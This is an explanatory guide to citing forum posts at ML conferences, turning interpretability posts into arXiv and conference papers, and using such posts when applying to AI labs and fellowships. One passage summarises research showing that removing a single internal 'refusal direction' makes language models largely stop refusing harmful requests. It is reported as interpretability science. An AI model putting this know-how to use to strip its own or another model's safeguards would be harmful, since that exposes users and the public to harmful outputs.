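An author who takes an idea from a post should cite the post. Forum authors should also cite the conventional papers they use, and NLP researchers have complained that forum authors neglect to. It is less clear how far authors must search for informal work they have never seen, and whether a reviewer may fault them for missing it.

For 2026, NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML gave different answers. So does ACL Rolling Review, the shared system that reviews papers for ACL's conferences.

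| Venue | What authors should cite | What may count against them |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | Any paper that influenced theirs, and contemporaneous papers | Overlap with papers that were online by 1 March 2026, refereed or not |
| ICLR 2026 | Recent or unrefereed work they know of, as a strong recommendation | Failure to compare with refereed work published before 24 July 2025 |
| ICML 2026 | Relevant earlier and concurrent work, though not necessarily all of it | Mainly omissions that would change the paper's conclusions |
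| ACL Rolling Review | Highly relevant earlier work | Missing references to work formally published at least three months before the deadline |

The biggest difference is between NeurIPS, which makes no distinction between arXiv papers and refereed ones, and ICLR, whose 2026 guide excused authors for not knowing about a paper that was only on arXiv. Under the ACL rules, which are closer to ICLR's, reviewers should mention a missing reference that is only a preprint as a suggestion, not as a weakness. ACL's undated *Reviewer Guidelines* likewise tell reviewers to point out uncited preprints but generally to give authors the benefit of the doubt, especially if the preprint is recent or has few citations.

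These rules refer to papers and preprints, and a forum post may be neither. Suppose a post from January 2026 describes a method, and a student who hasn't seen it submits a similar method to a conference. An ACL reviewer should at most suggest citing the post. Under ICLR's 2026 rule, a reviewer could tell the student about the post but could not reject the paper for not citing it. At NeurIPS, the omission would be more likely to count against the student, because the post appeared before March. The area chair, who oversees a submission's reviews, would probably have to decide whether the post counts as a paper. An ICML reviewer would consider whether the post changes the student's conclusions, and could treat the omission as minor if it doesn't.

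The student's position is worse if they had read the post, because leniency towards authors who miss a post does not excuse concealing one they used. NeurIPS requires authors to cite and discuss any paper that influenced their submission, even if it is recent. It also gives extra scrutiny to submissions that closely resemble contemporaneous work, in case of plagiarism or missing credit. For 2027, ICLR tells authors to cite all related work, including their own arXiv papers.

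Reviewers have obligations too. Under the ACL rules, a reviewer who says a result is not new has to name the earlier work, and authors can report a review that doesn't. For a revised paper, the three-month limit still runs from the original deadline, so a reviewer can't demand comparisons with work that came out in the meantime. NeurIPS also tells reviewers to support complaints about novelty with references. "People on LessWrong already know this" is therefore inadequate without a link to a specific post.

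Authors also have to cite their own posts without revealing who they are, since reviewing is anonymous. NeurIPS and ICLR both tell them to refer to their earlier work in the third person. If the submission is a version of something the authors have already made public, NeurIPS lets them leave an existing preprint uncited, and ICLR allows a nearly identical arXiv version as long as the submission doesn't refer to it explicitly. After acceptance, they can add a note linking the paper to the original post.

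Authors who use AI tools to find related work should open every post they cite. NeurIPS reports many cases of invented citations in literature reviews and treats them as a violation of its code of conduct. Invented forum posts are particularly hard to spot because real ones are often missing from Google Scholar too.

### Priority when a post comes first

The history of sparse autoencoders shows how a post can drop out of the record. Researchers train these small networks to separate a model's internal activity into more interpretable features. In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted an interim report on this method. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, including Sharkey, put a paper on arXiv in September 2023, and Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* in October.

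When Saphra and Wiegreffe introduce the method, they cite "Bricken et al., 2023; Cunningham et al., 2024". They omit the interim report and date Cunningham's paper by its conference version, so it seems to come after Anthropic's article. They were pointing readers to the method and made no claim about who came first, but a reader who inferred the order from the years would get it wrong.

Authors can avoid this by describing the history in the text, with the month of each post and preprint. They should also say what each one contributed, crediting a post for proposing a method, even if it offers little evidence, and a later paper for testing it.

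A preprint is the simplest protection for researchers who worry that someone else will publish first. NeurIPS says its preprint rules are meant to give authors a public date stamp while keeping review anonymous, and it doesn't reject papers because a version with the authors' names is on a personal website or social media. An archived copy or a repository deposit can give a post a comparable date. None of these dates proves that the result is correct or that nobody had it earlier.

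There is no general procedure for settling who was first, though a reviewer who raises an overlooked post may get it cited. Once a paper is public, the post's author can send the link and date to the paper's authors. It is best to do this early, because they can easily add a citation to an arXiv preprint by posting a new version, while correcting published proceedings takes more work.

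## Turning a post into an arXiv paper and a conference paper

Turning a post into a preprint that arXiv will accept takes more than changing the file format. Forum readers often know the author and the background to a post, but arXiv's moderators and a conference's reviewers may know neither. arXiv publishes its rules, but the evidence about the work of converting a post comes from a handful of authors who described their own conversions. People whose papers never appeared have had less reason to write about theirs.

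### The procedure

The first three steps are worth finishing before working on the text, because they can show that a result is already known or doesn't hold up.

1. Decide whether the post contains a research contribution. Nanda (2025), in *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher*, advises reducing a paper to between one and three claims, with the evidence for each and a reason to care. A well-analysed negative result can qualify. A summary of other people's work usually can't.
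2. Search for earlier work, including academic papers that use different terms. Nanda considers accidental repetition a common mistake in this field. For each close match, write a sentence on what the new result adds.
3. Add baselines and statistics. Compare the method with a simpler one and with a random control, then repeat the main experiment with other random seeds and on at least one other model. In exploratory work, a p-value (the chance of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect) just below 0.05 is weak evidence. Across 103 attempts to replicate psychology findings, 74% succeeded when the original p-value was 0.005 or lower, but only 28% when it was between 0.005 and 0.05.
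4. Restructure the text. Nanda suggests writing the abstract first, then an outline, the introduction, the figures and finally the rest. Say early on what is new. Add sections on related work and limitations, and move speculation and minor experiments to an appendix.
5. Typeset the paper in LaTeX, the document system that most machine learning researchers use, with a conference's template. arXiv prefers to receive the LaTeX source, and the template will serve again for a later submission.
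6. Settle authorship. Offer it to people who ran experiments or reshaped the argument, thank those who only commented, and write down who did what. Every author should approve the final text, because arXiv holds all of them responsible for it.
7. Choose a category. Machine learning (cs.LG) is the usual one for interpretability, and computation and language (cs.CL) also suits work on language models. Listing the paper in extra categories can expose it to extra moderators.
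8. Obtain an endorsement if the person submitting is new to the subject area.
9. Submit. A mathematician with 28 papers on arXiv said that this generally took under 15 minutes. Once the paper is public, link it and the post to each other.
10. Send the paper to a non-archival workshop, a conference or both. Authors who stop running experiments about a month before the deadline have time to get comments and revise.

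### How the grokking post became a paper

arXiv turned down at least two versions of the best-documented conversion in interpretability. On 15 August 2022, Nanda and Lieberum (2022), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, analysed grokking in a very small network. The network's task was to add numbers modulo 113, which means that sums wrap round at 113 as hours do on a clock, so 100 + 20 gives 7. It trained on 30% of the possible pairs, memorised them, and much later began to get the remaining pairs right.

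Nanda found that the network represented each number as a set of waves. For a wave of frequency *w*, it combined the two inputs *a* and *b* using a standard identity from trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

It then scored each possible answer *c* by adding up cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) over five frequencies. Each of these waves peaks at the correct answer. With a single wave, the next-best answer would score almost as high, but the five waves reinforce each other at the correct answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

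Nanda printed the post to a PDF and sent it to arXiv, which rejected it as a "Blog post", a kind of content it doesn't accept. Nanda then paid about $200 for a LaTeX version, but arXiv rejected that too, without giving a reason. Other forum users had blamed the formatting. One reported that an arXiv moderator liked the content, and another had got a paper accepted by making a Word document look like LaTeX.

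The January 2023 arXiv paper, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), differed from the post in much more than layout.

| | Post, August 2022 | Paper, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | Grokking is closely related to sudden improvements during training | Interpretability can reveal gradual progress behind a sudden improvement |
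| Authors | Two | Five |
| Tests of the explanation | Several, partly in an accompanying notebook | A section of tests covering each part of the network |
| Other networks | Several, but not exhaustively | Appendices on other random seeds, architectures and prime numbers |
| Speculation | Two sections of the main text | Largely in an appendix |

The tests are ablations, in which researchers remove or replace part of a network to see the effect. In the main network, 433 of the 512 neurons closely followed a simple formula based on one frequency. Replacing their outputs with the formula increased the network's loss, a measure of its error, by only 3%. Removing any of the five key frequencies from the network's output made its performance significantly worse, while removing all the other frequencies cut the loss by 70%.

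Nanda and colleagues then applied the same idea to earlier stages of training. They measured restricted loss, the network's error when it can use only the five key frequencies, and excluded loss, its error on the training data when it can use everything except those frequencies. For about the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised. Excluded loss then rose until about pass 9,400, showing that the network was coming to rely on the wave method even though it still did badly on unseen pairs. It improved abruptly on those pairs only in the last phase, up to about pass 14,000, as it lost what it had memorised.

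Nanda had already used excluded loss in the post. According to the paper's contribution statement, Jacob Steinhardt suggested the framing around progress measures, and Jess Smith ran experiments with other seeds and settings. Lawrence Chan worked on the framing and technical writing, examined how well the results held for other networks, and added a measure of how strongly the network concentrated on a few frequencies. The paper states that its measures are specific to small networks on one task and can't predict when a sudden improvement will happen.

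ICLR's deadline was in late September 2022, about six weeks after the post, so the paper went to reviewers before it appeared on arXiv. ICLR selected the paper for an oral presentation and labelled it top 25%. In a later comment on *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda wrote that submitting to ICLR had made the writing, ideas and experiments much better and clearer, largely because of Chan, who did almost all of that work. Nanda found the academic conventions tedious and was sorry that some of the more interesting speculation ended up in an appendix.

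It is impossible to say which change satisfied arXiv, because by January the paper had a new structure, more evidence and an academic co-author, and arXiv had explained only the first rejection. Researchers still cite the paper for its analysis. Barez and colleagues do so in their November 2026 survey, where they describe grokking as the setting in which researchers have demonstrated progress measures most completely.

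### Refusal and sparse autoencoders

The work on refusal, in which a chatbot turns down harmful requests, appeared in two posts before it became a paper. On 8 December 2023, Andy Arditi, writing as andyrdt (2023), described initial experiments on one model, Llama-2-7b-chat, in *Refusal mechanisms*. A small set of the model's attention heads was enough to make it refuse harmless requests. The post described this as far from a full picture, and its authors hoped to build on it.

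By 27 April 2024, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had changed their approach because tracing individual components had given them little insight. In *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, they averaged a model's internal states, each a long list of numbers, over harmful instructions and over harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the space of possible states. Models largely stopped refusing harmful requests when they removed this direction, and started refusing harmless ones when they added it. This worked in several model families, on models of up to 72 billion parameters.

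Arditi and colleagues labelled the second post a preview of a forthcoming paper and said they were still making the methods and evaluations more rigorous. The comments helped with one part of the conversion. The day after publication, following a discussion about what was new, the team added a related work section acknowledging that their results on inducing refusal overlapped significantly with an earlier paper, which had not reported results on preventing refusal.

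The paper reached arXiv on 17 June, seven weeks after the preview. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) covered 13 models and had two more authors than the preview, Daniel Paleka and Nina Panickssery (formerly Rimsky), both acknowledged in the April post for their comments. It appeared at ICML's mechanistic interpretability workshop that summer and in the main conference at NeurIPS in December. Seven weeks is fast, and a lone author shouldn't plan on it. The team had done the work in MATS, supervised by Nanda and Wes Gurnee, and had planned the paper before publishing the preview.

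Research on sparse autoencoders took a longer route to publication, and most of the authors changed between the interim report and the paper by Cunningham and colleagues. The paper compared the features the method found in language models with individual neurons, random directions and two standard statistical methods. Those comparisons let readers judge whether the new method was better than simpler ones.

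| Work | First post | arXiv | Main conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grokking | August 2022 | January 2023 | ICLR, May 2023 |
| Refusal | December 2023 | June 2024 | NeurIPS, December 2024 |
| Sparse autoencoders | December 2022 | September 2023 | ICLR, May 2024 |

Each piece of work therefore took 9 to 17 months to go from first post to conference. An author who needs a conference paper for an application next winter should already have published the post.

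### What conversion costs

The most precise figures come from a paper outside interpretability, on why people work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems. Its first author guessed that writing the original post took under 20 hours, not counting the reading and thinking, which were part of a larger project. The same author logged 89 hours turning the post into a paper, and a co-author estimated another 20 to 60, so the conversion took at least five times as long as writing the post. The co-author was surprised by the total but thought that much of the time had gone into adding valuable explanation, figures and citations, while adopting a scholarly style and fighting with LaTeX margins had added nothing of substance.

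That co-author had worked on two other conversions, neither about interpretability. A paper on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to fail once people aim for it, took several people about a hundred hours on top of the time spent on the post and its discussion. Converting a report from a project on modelling AI risk cost only a couple of thousand dollars, for a few dozen hours of editing. Its authors skipped LaTeX and used screenshots as diagrams. The project had already taken at least a thousand hours.

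In the same forum discussion, a machine learning researcher suggested that a post probably shouldn't go on arXiv unless its content took more than 300 hours of work. The researcher worried that a flood of unfinished ideas would annoy the moderators, and said that a first research project usually isn't good enough. This was a personal rule of thumb. arXiv has no such threshold, and the Goodhart post's paper is there even though the post took significantly less than 300 hours.

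In 2025, Nanda called the extra effort small for authors who already had a high-quality post, which probably explains much of the difference from the 89 hours. A good experimental post already has figures, controls and a clear account of the method, while the agent foundations authors had to write more text and make figures. Nanda also had years of experience producing papers, and the grokking post had not been easy to convert even though it was certainly of high quality. A first-time author would be wise to plan for 89 hours.

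### arXiv's current rules

Nanda's 2025 guide also predates three changes at arXiv, which has since become stricter about what it accepts and from whom.

| Rule | Date | Posts it affects most |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science surveys and position papers need peer review first | October 2025 | Literature reviews, overviews of open problems, arguments about research strategy |
| An institutional email address no longer secures endorsement by itself | 21 January 2026 | Any post by someone new to the subject area, including university students |
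| Unchecked AI-generated text can bring a one-year ban | May 2026 | Any post that the author expanded or referenced with AI |

The October rule, which arXiv announced in *Attention Authors*, hardly affects a post that reports new experiments. For a survey or position paper, a workshop's review generally doesn't meet arXiv's requirement. Conceptual posts are harder to classify. If the agent foundations paper were submitted today, a moderator might well class it as a position paper. An author whose post combines an experiment with an argument about where the field should go can put the experiment in the paper and leave the argument on the forum.

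According to Library Learning Space (2026), first-time submitters needed only an email address from a reputable institution before the January rule. That is no longer enough, though people who have already posted in the same section are exempt. Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, described the change as an attempt to reduce fraudulent submissions. Some authors can still qualify automatically. In mathematics, according to arXiv's *Math Endorsement* page, they may do so if they have an institutional address and have claimed ownership of a paper that a co-author submitted. Students in any field therefore have reason to claim the papers they have helped to write.

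An author who needs an endorser can start with the papers in their reference list. Each abstract page on arXiv has a link that shows which of the paper's authors can endorse. Endorsers must have written a certain number of papers in the area that were submitted to arXiv between three months and five years ago. The author should send the draft and arXiv's six-character code to one suitable person, since arXiv considers mass emails inappropriate. Endorsers don't have to check that the work is correct, but they should know the author or see the paper, and confirm that it suits the subject area. Moderators may still decline an endorsed paper. If a co-author already qualifies, that person can submit the paper.

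The third rule allows authors to use AI but holds them responsible for the results. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, says that each author takes full responsibility for a paper's contents, however they were generated (quoted in FlowingData, 2026). A co-author who didn't use AI is therefore at risk too. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that the threshold is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". Examples include references to papers that don't exist and a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers. According to TechSpot, moderators must verify the evidence before arXiv imposes a penalty, and authors can appeal. After the year ends, any later submission must first be accepted by a peer-reviewed venue, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports.

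A converted post is most likely to break this rule in its reference list. Many posts link to their sources in the text, so the author has to build a bibliography at the end and may be tempted to ask a chatbot for one. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, found in a test of 100 references that AI search tools that retrieve real papers and check citations with code almost never invent references. These tools do sometimes cite a real paper for a claim it doesn't support.

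### Anonymity and dual submission

A public post under the author's name doesn't break the anonymity rules of NeurIPS, ICLR, ICML or the ACL conferences, which apply to the files that authors submit. For example, Nanda's name was on the grokking post weeks before the ICLR deadline, and the refusal paper was on arXiv with its authors' names while NeurIPS, which closed for submissions in May 2024, was reviewing it. ACL used to bar authors from posting a named preprint in the month before a deadline and during review, but dropped that restriction in early 2024.

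Posts contain many clues to their authors' identity, so a submission based on one needs more careful anonymising than an ordinary paper. The published grokking paper links to a notebook on Nanda's personal website and thanks Anthropic's interpretability team for mentoring him. An anonymous version has to leave out both. Authors should also remove the name of their fellowship and links to personal code repositories, and check the PDF's hidden author field. They can upload the code as an anonymous archive. A reviewer may still recognise the work from the forum, but the authors have not broken the anonymity rule if their files don't identify them.

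Dual submission means sending the same work to two archival venues at once, or to a second after the first has published it. Conferences forbid it because it uses up reviewers' time and could lead to duplicate publication. Forum posts, lab thread articles and preprints don't count because they are not archival. Nanda notes that non-archival workshops don't count either, which is why the refusal team could use the same paper at ICML's workshop and at NeurIPS. If a workshop offers both options, the author has to choose the non-archival one when submitting, since it may be too late to switch after the proceedings are out. An author who splits a long post into two papers should make sure the papers don't share a main result, or a conference may treat them as the same work.

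### Common failures

Some of these problems appear only after weeks of waiting, but most have earlier signs.

| Failure | How it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The file looks like a printed web page | arXiv rejects it as a blog post | Rewrite it as a paper before typesetting it |
| The post is really a survey or an argument | arXiv asks for evidence of peer review | Submit to a journal or conference first |
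| The result is already known | A commenter or reviewer names an earlier paper | Cite it and narrow the claim |
| The evidence comes from one model or one seed | The effect shrinks when the author repeats the experiment | Report the variation, or limit the claim to that model |
| The paper includes everything in the post | Two readers disagree about its main claim | Cut it to three claims at most |
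| The text depends on forum knowledge | An outside reader gets stuck on the first page | Define terms and explain why the question matters |
| The references came from a chatbot | A title can't be found, or a link leads to a different paper | Open every source and correct the entry |
| The submission reveals its authors | The conference rejects it without review | Check links, acknowledgements and file details |
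| The author list omits a contributor | Someone asks for credit after the paper is public | Agree on authorship before submitting |

A researcher who has never seen the post can catch several of these problems in an hour. The author should ask them for a two-sentence summary of the draft and the most obvious objection to it. If the summary is wrong, the abstract probably needs work. If the author has already answered the objection in the forum comments, the answer belongs in the paper.

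When arXiv rejects a paper without explanation, the author can still submit it to a conference, which doesn't require a preprint. The reviewers will at least give reasons for their decision. If they accept the paper, it will also meet arXiv's requirement for surveys and position papers.

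## Using and judging posts in applications to AI labs and fellowships

Researchers can use their public posts and preprints to apply for jobs at AI companies or for research fellowships. The evidence on how much this helps comes from job adverts, Nanda's account of hiring, and surveys and interviews by the fellowship programme MATS. Nobody seems to have compared similar applicants with and without posts, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

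### What a recruiter can learn from a post

A post shows that its author finished a project and was willing to let others look for mistakes in it. Nanda considers a record of projects completed from start to finish the best sign of research skill.

A recruiter who knows the field can learn something about an author's judgement from the details of the experiments. Without rerunning anything, they can see whether the post has baselines and randomly chosen examples, and whether it separates predictions made before an experiment from explanations added afterwards. A series of posts can also show when someone changed course, as the two posts on refusal do.

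Clear writing is easy to judge and matters to employers. Anthropic's job advert *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, which was online in January 2026, describes the company as looking for people who can explain the motivation for their work and who like writing up results, even null ones. An applicant with a well-explained failed experiment therefore has good reason to include it.

Forum comments show how an author responds to criticism. The refusal team, for example, promptly added a related work section. Votes are less informative, since they partly reflect how many people already follow the author. One former fellow told MATS that they wanted to avoid producing results that get some LessWrong upvotes and are then forgotten.

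A post's author list doesn't show who did what. This is a particular problem with work from fellowships, because mentors often suggest the project. Nanda recommends that beginners accept these suggestions, since coming up with good ideas is the slowest research skill to learn. But a recruiter then can't credit the applicant with the idea.

The result may also be wrong. Nanda warns that even a well-known co-author doesn't guarantee that a result is correct, and he is sure that at least one paper he co-authored in the previous year or two is substantially false. A recruiter who can't check the result should judge how the author tested it and give little weight to how exciting it sounds.

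Engineering skill is the hardest thing to infer from a post. Many interpretability experiments fit in a notebook and run on a small model, while staff at a large AI company work in a complex codebase shared with hundreds of colleagues. AI coding tools add to the uncertainty, because a tidy notebook is no longer evidence that its author could have written the code alone.

### What employers ask for in writing

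Anthropic gives the clearest written encouragement to people with informal work. On its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, the company tells applicants to put interesting independent research, thoughtful blog posts or open-source contributions at the top of their resume. As of 30 November 2026, it also says there that about half of its technical staff have PhDs and about half had no machine learning experience before they joined.

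These figures cover the whole technical staff, and interpretability researchers may differ. The figures also don't rule out an advantage for applicants with PhDs. Few people have a PhD, so a workforce in which half do may reflect a strong preference for them or a large number of applicants who have one. In its advice about blog posts, Anthropic tells applicants what it wants to see first, but not how many people it has hired because of a post.

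In its advert for interpretability scientists, Anthropic asks for a strong track record of scientific research in any field and some work on interpretability, which is a higher bar than its careers page might suggest. The minimum formal qualification is a bachelor's degree in a related field or equivalent experience. A physicist with several journal papers and one good interpretability post fits these criteria well. An applicant with only the post would have to persuade the team that it amounts to a strong record.

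The same advert lists several unrefereed articles from the Transformer Circuits Thread as the team's notable publications, so the team is unlikely to dismiss an applicant's work just because it wasn't refereed.

OpenAI puts more emphasis on research training and practical experience with models. For its *Researcher, Alignment* job, it asks for a PhD or equivalent research experience in computer science, cognitive science or a similar field. The *Researcher, Alignment, CoT Monitorability* job involves monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI's 886 vacancies on 4 December 2026 included both jobs and a separate one for an interpretability researcher on the alignment team. The jobs in the table are therefore only a rough guide to the third job's requirements.

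| Job | Research background | Practical skills |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, interpretability scientist | Strong record in any field and some interpretability work | Python, running experiments, explaining results |
| OpenAI, alignment researcher | PhD or equivalent research experience | Willingness to take on varied tasks for the team |
| OpenAI, chain-of-thought monitoring | Depth in alignment, interpretability, model behaviour or a related area | Strong experience of training, evaluating or debugging large models |

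Informal work can count as "equivalent experience", but the applicant has to show that it does. A link to a post is a start, and it helps to add a line on how long the project took, what the applicant did and whether anyone has since used or reproduced the result.

Google DeepMind, Goodfire, the nonprofit lab Transluce and the UK government's AI Security Institute also employ interpretability researchers, but they don't all recruit at the same time. When Nanda listed them in September 2025, Google DeepMind's team hoped to hire in early 2026 and the institute's interpretability team was not hiring. Goodfire had recently raised $50 million and was looking for people to work on both products and fundamental research. The balance between engineering and research varies from job to job, so someone applying to several of these employers needs evidence of both.

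### Nanda's account of hiring

Nanda, who hires for Google DeepMind, gives more detail in his 2025 advice than a job advert does. He writes that hiring is uncertain because managers have limited information and every applicant tries to look like the perfect fit, so managers rely on evidence that is hard to fake. He considers good public research the best such evidence. If it is strong enough, interviewers may mainly check for warning signs and confirm that the applicant can write code and run experiments.

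Besides research skill, Nanda looks for people who understand the field's main ideas, can turn a vague question into a concrete experiment, and are sceptical of their own results. He particularly values research taste, the ability to choose promising questions and see them through, because it is rare. Productivity and conscientiousness are very hard to assess in an interview, so he relies on a public record of interesting work and on references from people he trusts.

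Posts, posters and talks can't replace engineering ability. Nanda says that weak engineering is one of the most common reasons his team rejects researchers who otherwise seem promising. He advises gaining experience in larger codebases and programming alongside more experienced people. A contribution to a widely used interpretability library would give a recruiter direct evidence of engineering skill, including other people's comments on the code.

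Nanda has remarked that peer review matters less in mechanistic interpretability than in most academic subfields. For applicants to his team, this probably means that a careful preprint or post can largely substitute for a conference paper. But his opinion doesn't bind other employers, or even the recruiters at his own company who may screen applications first.

A post can also help before any vacancy opens. Nanda suggests asking a paper's first author for a conversation about the work, since first authors usually have more time than famous senior researchers. The email should begin with the most impressive relevant fact about the sender and include a question that the recipient can answer quickly. Linking to a post that extends the recipient's paper is useful because such a post takes effort to write. If the conversation goes well, it may lead to a collaboration and eventually a reference.

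### What MATS knows about its alumni

In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed people who had taken part in its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two (46%) replied.

Of those who replied, 68% had published alignment research during or since the programme. LessWrong posts were the most common kind of publication, at 45%, ahead of conference papers. Only 20% of respondents had a PhD, while 40% had at most a master's degree and 40% had at most a bachelor's. About half were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently.

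The missing replies could change these figures a great deal. A 46% response rate implies about 157 alumni, of whom about 49 said they had published. The true share could be anywhere from 31%, if none of the non-respondents had published, to 85%, if all of them had. People with something to report are often more willing to answer a survey, so the true figure may well be below the reported 68%.

Just over half of the survey's respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer. When asked how MATS had helped them in hiring, 49% mentioned better research or technical skills and 38% mentioned legible career capital (recognisable credentials). MATS doesn't make clear whether the 38% refers to all respondents or only those who had been through hiring rounds, and the 45% for LessWrong posts is similarly unclear.

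The 38% does not measure the value of posts, because fellows also leave MATS with a mentor's reference, the programme's name on their resume and often a paper. One respondent credited the skills and workshop paper from the programme for a job in AI alignment. To learn whether posts helped, MATS would have to compare the job offers of alumni who wrote only posts, alumni who also wrote papers, and alumni who published nothing.

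Some evidence suggests that fellows didn't think posts were enough. MATS reported that at the end of its winter 2023–24 programme, in which about half the presentations involved interpretability, over 60% of scholars still considered their publication record an obstacle to a career in alignment.

MATS has grown since then. It counted 446 fellows and more than 150 co-authored papers over its first four years, and it reports that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security. These figures come from calls for applicants, where a programme naturally presents itself well. They include papers but not LessWrong posts, so we can't tell from them whether posts are still the most common output.

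### How MATS selects fellows

MATS's *Summer 2026* describes a programme planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Applicants began with a form that took one or two hours. MATS said beforehand that those who advanced would then face reference checks, coding tests, work tests and interviews, depending on the mentors they chose. A post is therefore one piece of evidence among several, and probably matters most at the start, when reviewers know least about the applicant.

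*MATS fellow selection* (2026), a set of 31 statistical analyses dated 10 May, gives a much more detailed description. It names no author or organisation. Someone with access to MATS's internal records probably produced it, since it includes data on applications and mentors' ratings, but it deserves less weight than a report MATS has signed. Its text is also inconsistent with its tables in places.

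According to this analysis, about 2,200 people applied for summer 2026 and about 120 received offers. An AI model screened the applications and scored them, and roughly 600 people went on to choose mentors, who ranked them. For empirical research, the score was:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

Before applying the formula, the scorers adjusted research skills for relevance. Experience that directly matched the chosen mentors' work counted in full, adjacent experience counted for 85%, and distant experience for 60%. Suppose two applicants each score 6 out of 10 for both technical and soft skills. One has interpretability posts that earn 7 for research skills, and the other has a conference paper that earns 9. If both want an interpretability mentor and the paper is on a distant topic, the applicant with posts gets 6.5 and the one with the paper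 gets 5.7. If the paper is on an adjacent topic, the applicant with the paper scores higher, at 6.8. These research scores are invented, since the analysis doesn't cover how the model rated posts against papers.

The mentors' own choices point to a somewhat different mix of skills. *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* reports that mentors ranked only 41 of the 604 people who applied to at least one of eight empirical interpretability groups. Among the 325 with complete scores, mathematics was the strongest predictor of being ranked. An applicant one standard deviation higher in mathematics had about three times the odds, with the other scores held equal. Research skills roughly doubled the odds, while software engineering made almost no difference.

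That appears to conflict with Nanda's emphasis on engineering, but the earlier stage had already filtered people partly on technical skills, and a three-month fellowship requires less work in large codebases than a job at an AI company. The estimates are also imprecise because so few applicants succeeded. They exclude Nanda's own fellows, whom he selects separately.

Nothing in an application, including posts, predicts performance very well. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares application data with the ratings that mentors later gave fellows. The data accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three successive cohorts. Scores on a timed coding test predicted admission well but had almost no relationship with later ratings. This may be partly because only successful applicants received ratings, so the comparison excludes the weakest performers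 on the test.

*Do application features predict post-program publications?* found that, in two cohorts, a reviewer's score for an applicant's publication record contributed more than any other feature to the forecast of later publications. The samples were small, and the study tested its model on the same people used to fit it, which makes a forecast look more accurate than it is. People who have published before may also be more inclined to publish again, whether or not they are better researchers.

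The analysis also includes a newer alumni survey, from the third quarter of 2025, with 123 self-selected respondents. When asked how MATS had affected their careers, 32 mentioned skills, 30 a stronger resume, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. *Where do MATS alumni go?* says in its text that connections and the resume dominated, although skills came first in its table. The counts are close enough that the order hardly matters. Credentials and personal contacts both seem to have mattered to many of these alumni.

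### Why a trusted endorsement can outweigh a publication

MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety in the last quarter of 2025 to find out what employers wanted. The main problem they described was a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise junior ones. An organisation with little time for supervision can't risk a hiring mistake, so it prefers people who can work independently from the start.

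A finished post or paper shows a project's outcome, but someone who worked with the author knows how much help they needed, how quickly they worked and what they did when an experiment failed. The report therefore concludes that direct experience of working with someone, or a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague, is much richer evidence than credentials, interviews or even publications. Employers give little weight to general praise from a professor because they assume that every professor calls their students brilliant. Nanda considers most references useless unless he knows the referee or understands the conventions for references in the referee's country.

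MATS describes its report as a synthesis of impressions and doesn't say how many interviewees held each view. The report covers technical AI safety and some governance work, without separate results for interpretability. MATS also benefits from the conclusion, because its fellowship provides the supervised experience and endorsement that the report recommends. But Nanda's account is consistent with that conclusion, as is the unsigned selection analysis, which found that references from AI safety organisations were more strongly linked to admission than other references.

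This puts people without contacts at a disadvantage. A researcher working alone in a country with no AI safety organisation can publish a post, but can't easily get a reference that a London or San Francisco team will trust. The post may be most useful to them for meeting a collaborator who can later vouch for them. In the 2024 survey, 63% of MATS alumni had met a research collaborator through the programme, and nearly half still wanted more such connections.

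Some interviewees suggested four-week work trials, which would let an organisation assess many more people than a three-month fellowship. Others wanted mentors to fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence. Even three months was often too short to tell whether someone could work without close supervision.

The interviewees also expected AI to reduce demand within two to five years for junior people who mainly run other people's experiments. Experienced engineers were already getting more out of AI tools because they could recognise badly designed code. If that continues, employers will probably be less impressed by posts that report routine experiments and more impressed by those that address a well-chosen question or identify an error in published work.

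### The careers of Olah and Nanda

People who recommend informal publishing often point to Chris Olah, who has no university degree and became known partly through a personal blog that explained neural networks with clear diagrams. He worked at Google and OpenAI, then co-founded Anthropic, where he leads interpretability research. His career shows that a blog can get someone noticed by leading AI labs.

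Besides his blog, Olah co-wrote conventional research papers, including one at ICML in 2017, and co-founded Distill. He started when few people studied the internals of neural networks in this way, so employers had no established credential to compare him against. A newcomer today competes with graduates of fellowships and doctoral programmes who have already published on the subject.

Nanda's career is a more recent example. Before his post on grokking drew wide attention, he had studied mathematics at Cambridge and worked with Olah on Anthropic's interpretability team, where he co-authored *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. By the time he joined Google DeepMind, ICLR had accepted the grokking work or was about to publish it. The post probably helped him get hired, but a recruiter could also have relied on his job at Anthropic, colleagues there who knew his work, and the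 conference paper.

Both examples may suffer from survivorship bias. Readers hear about bloggers who became research leaders because research leaders have an audience. Someone who wrote three careful posts, received no job offers and returned to software engineering is much less likely to write about it.

Looking only at successful researchers can be misleading. Suppose that 500 people publish a serious interpretability post and ten of them get jobs at AI companies. A survey of those ten would find that all of them had written a post, even though only 2% of the people who wrote one got a job. To know whether posting made any difference, one would also need the success rate of similar people who didn't post.

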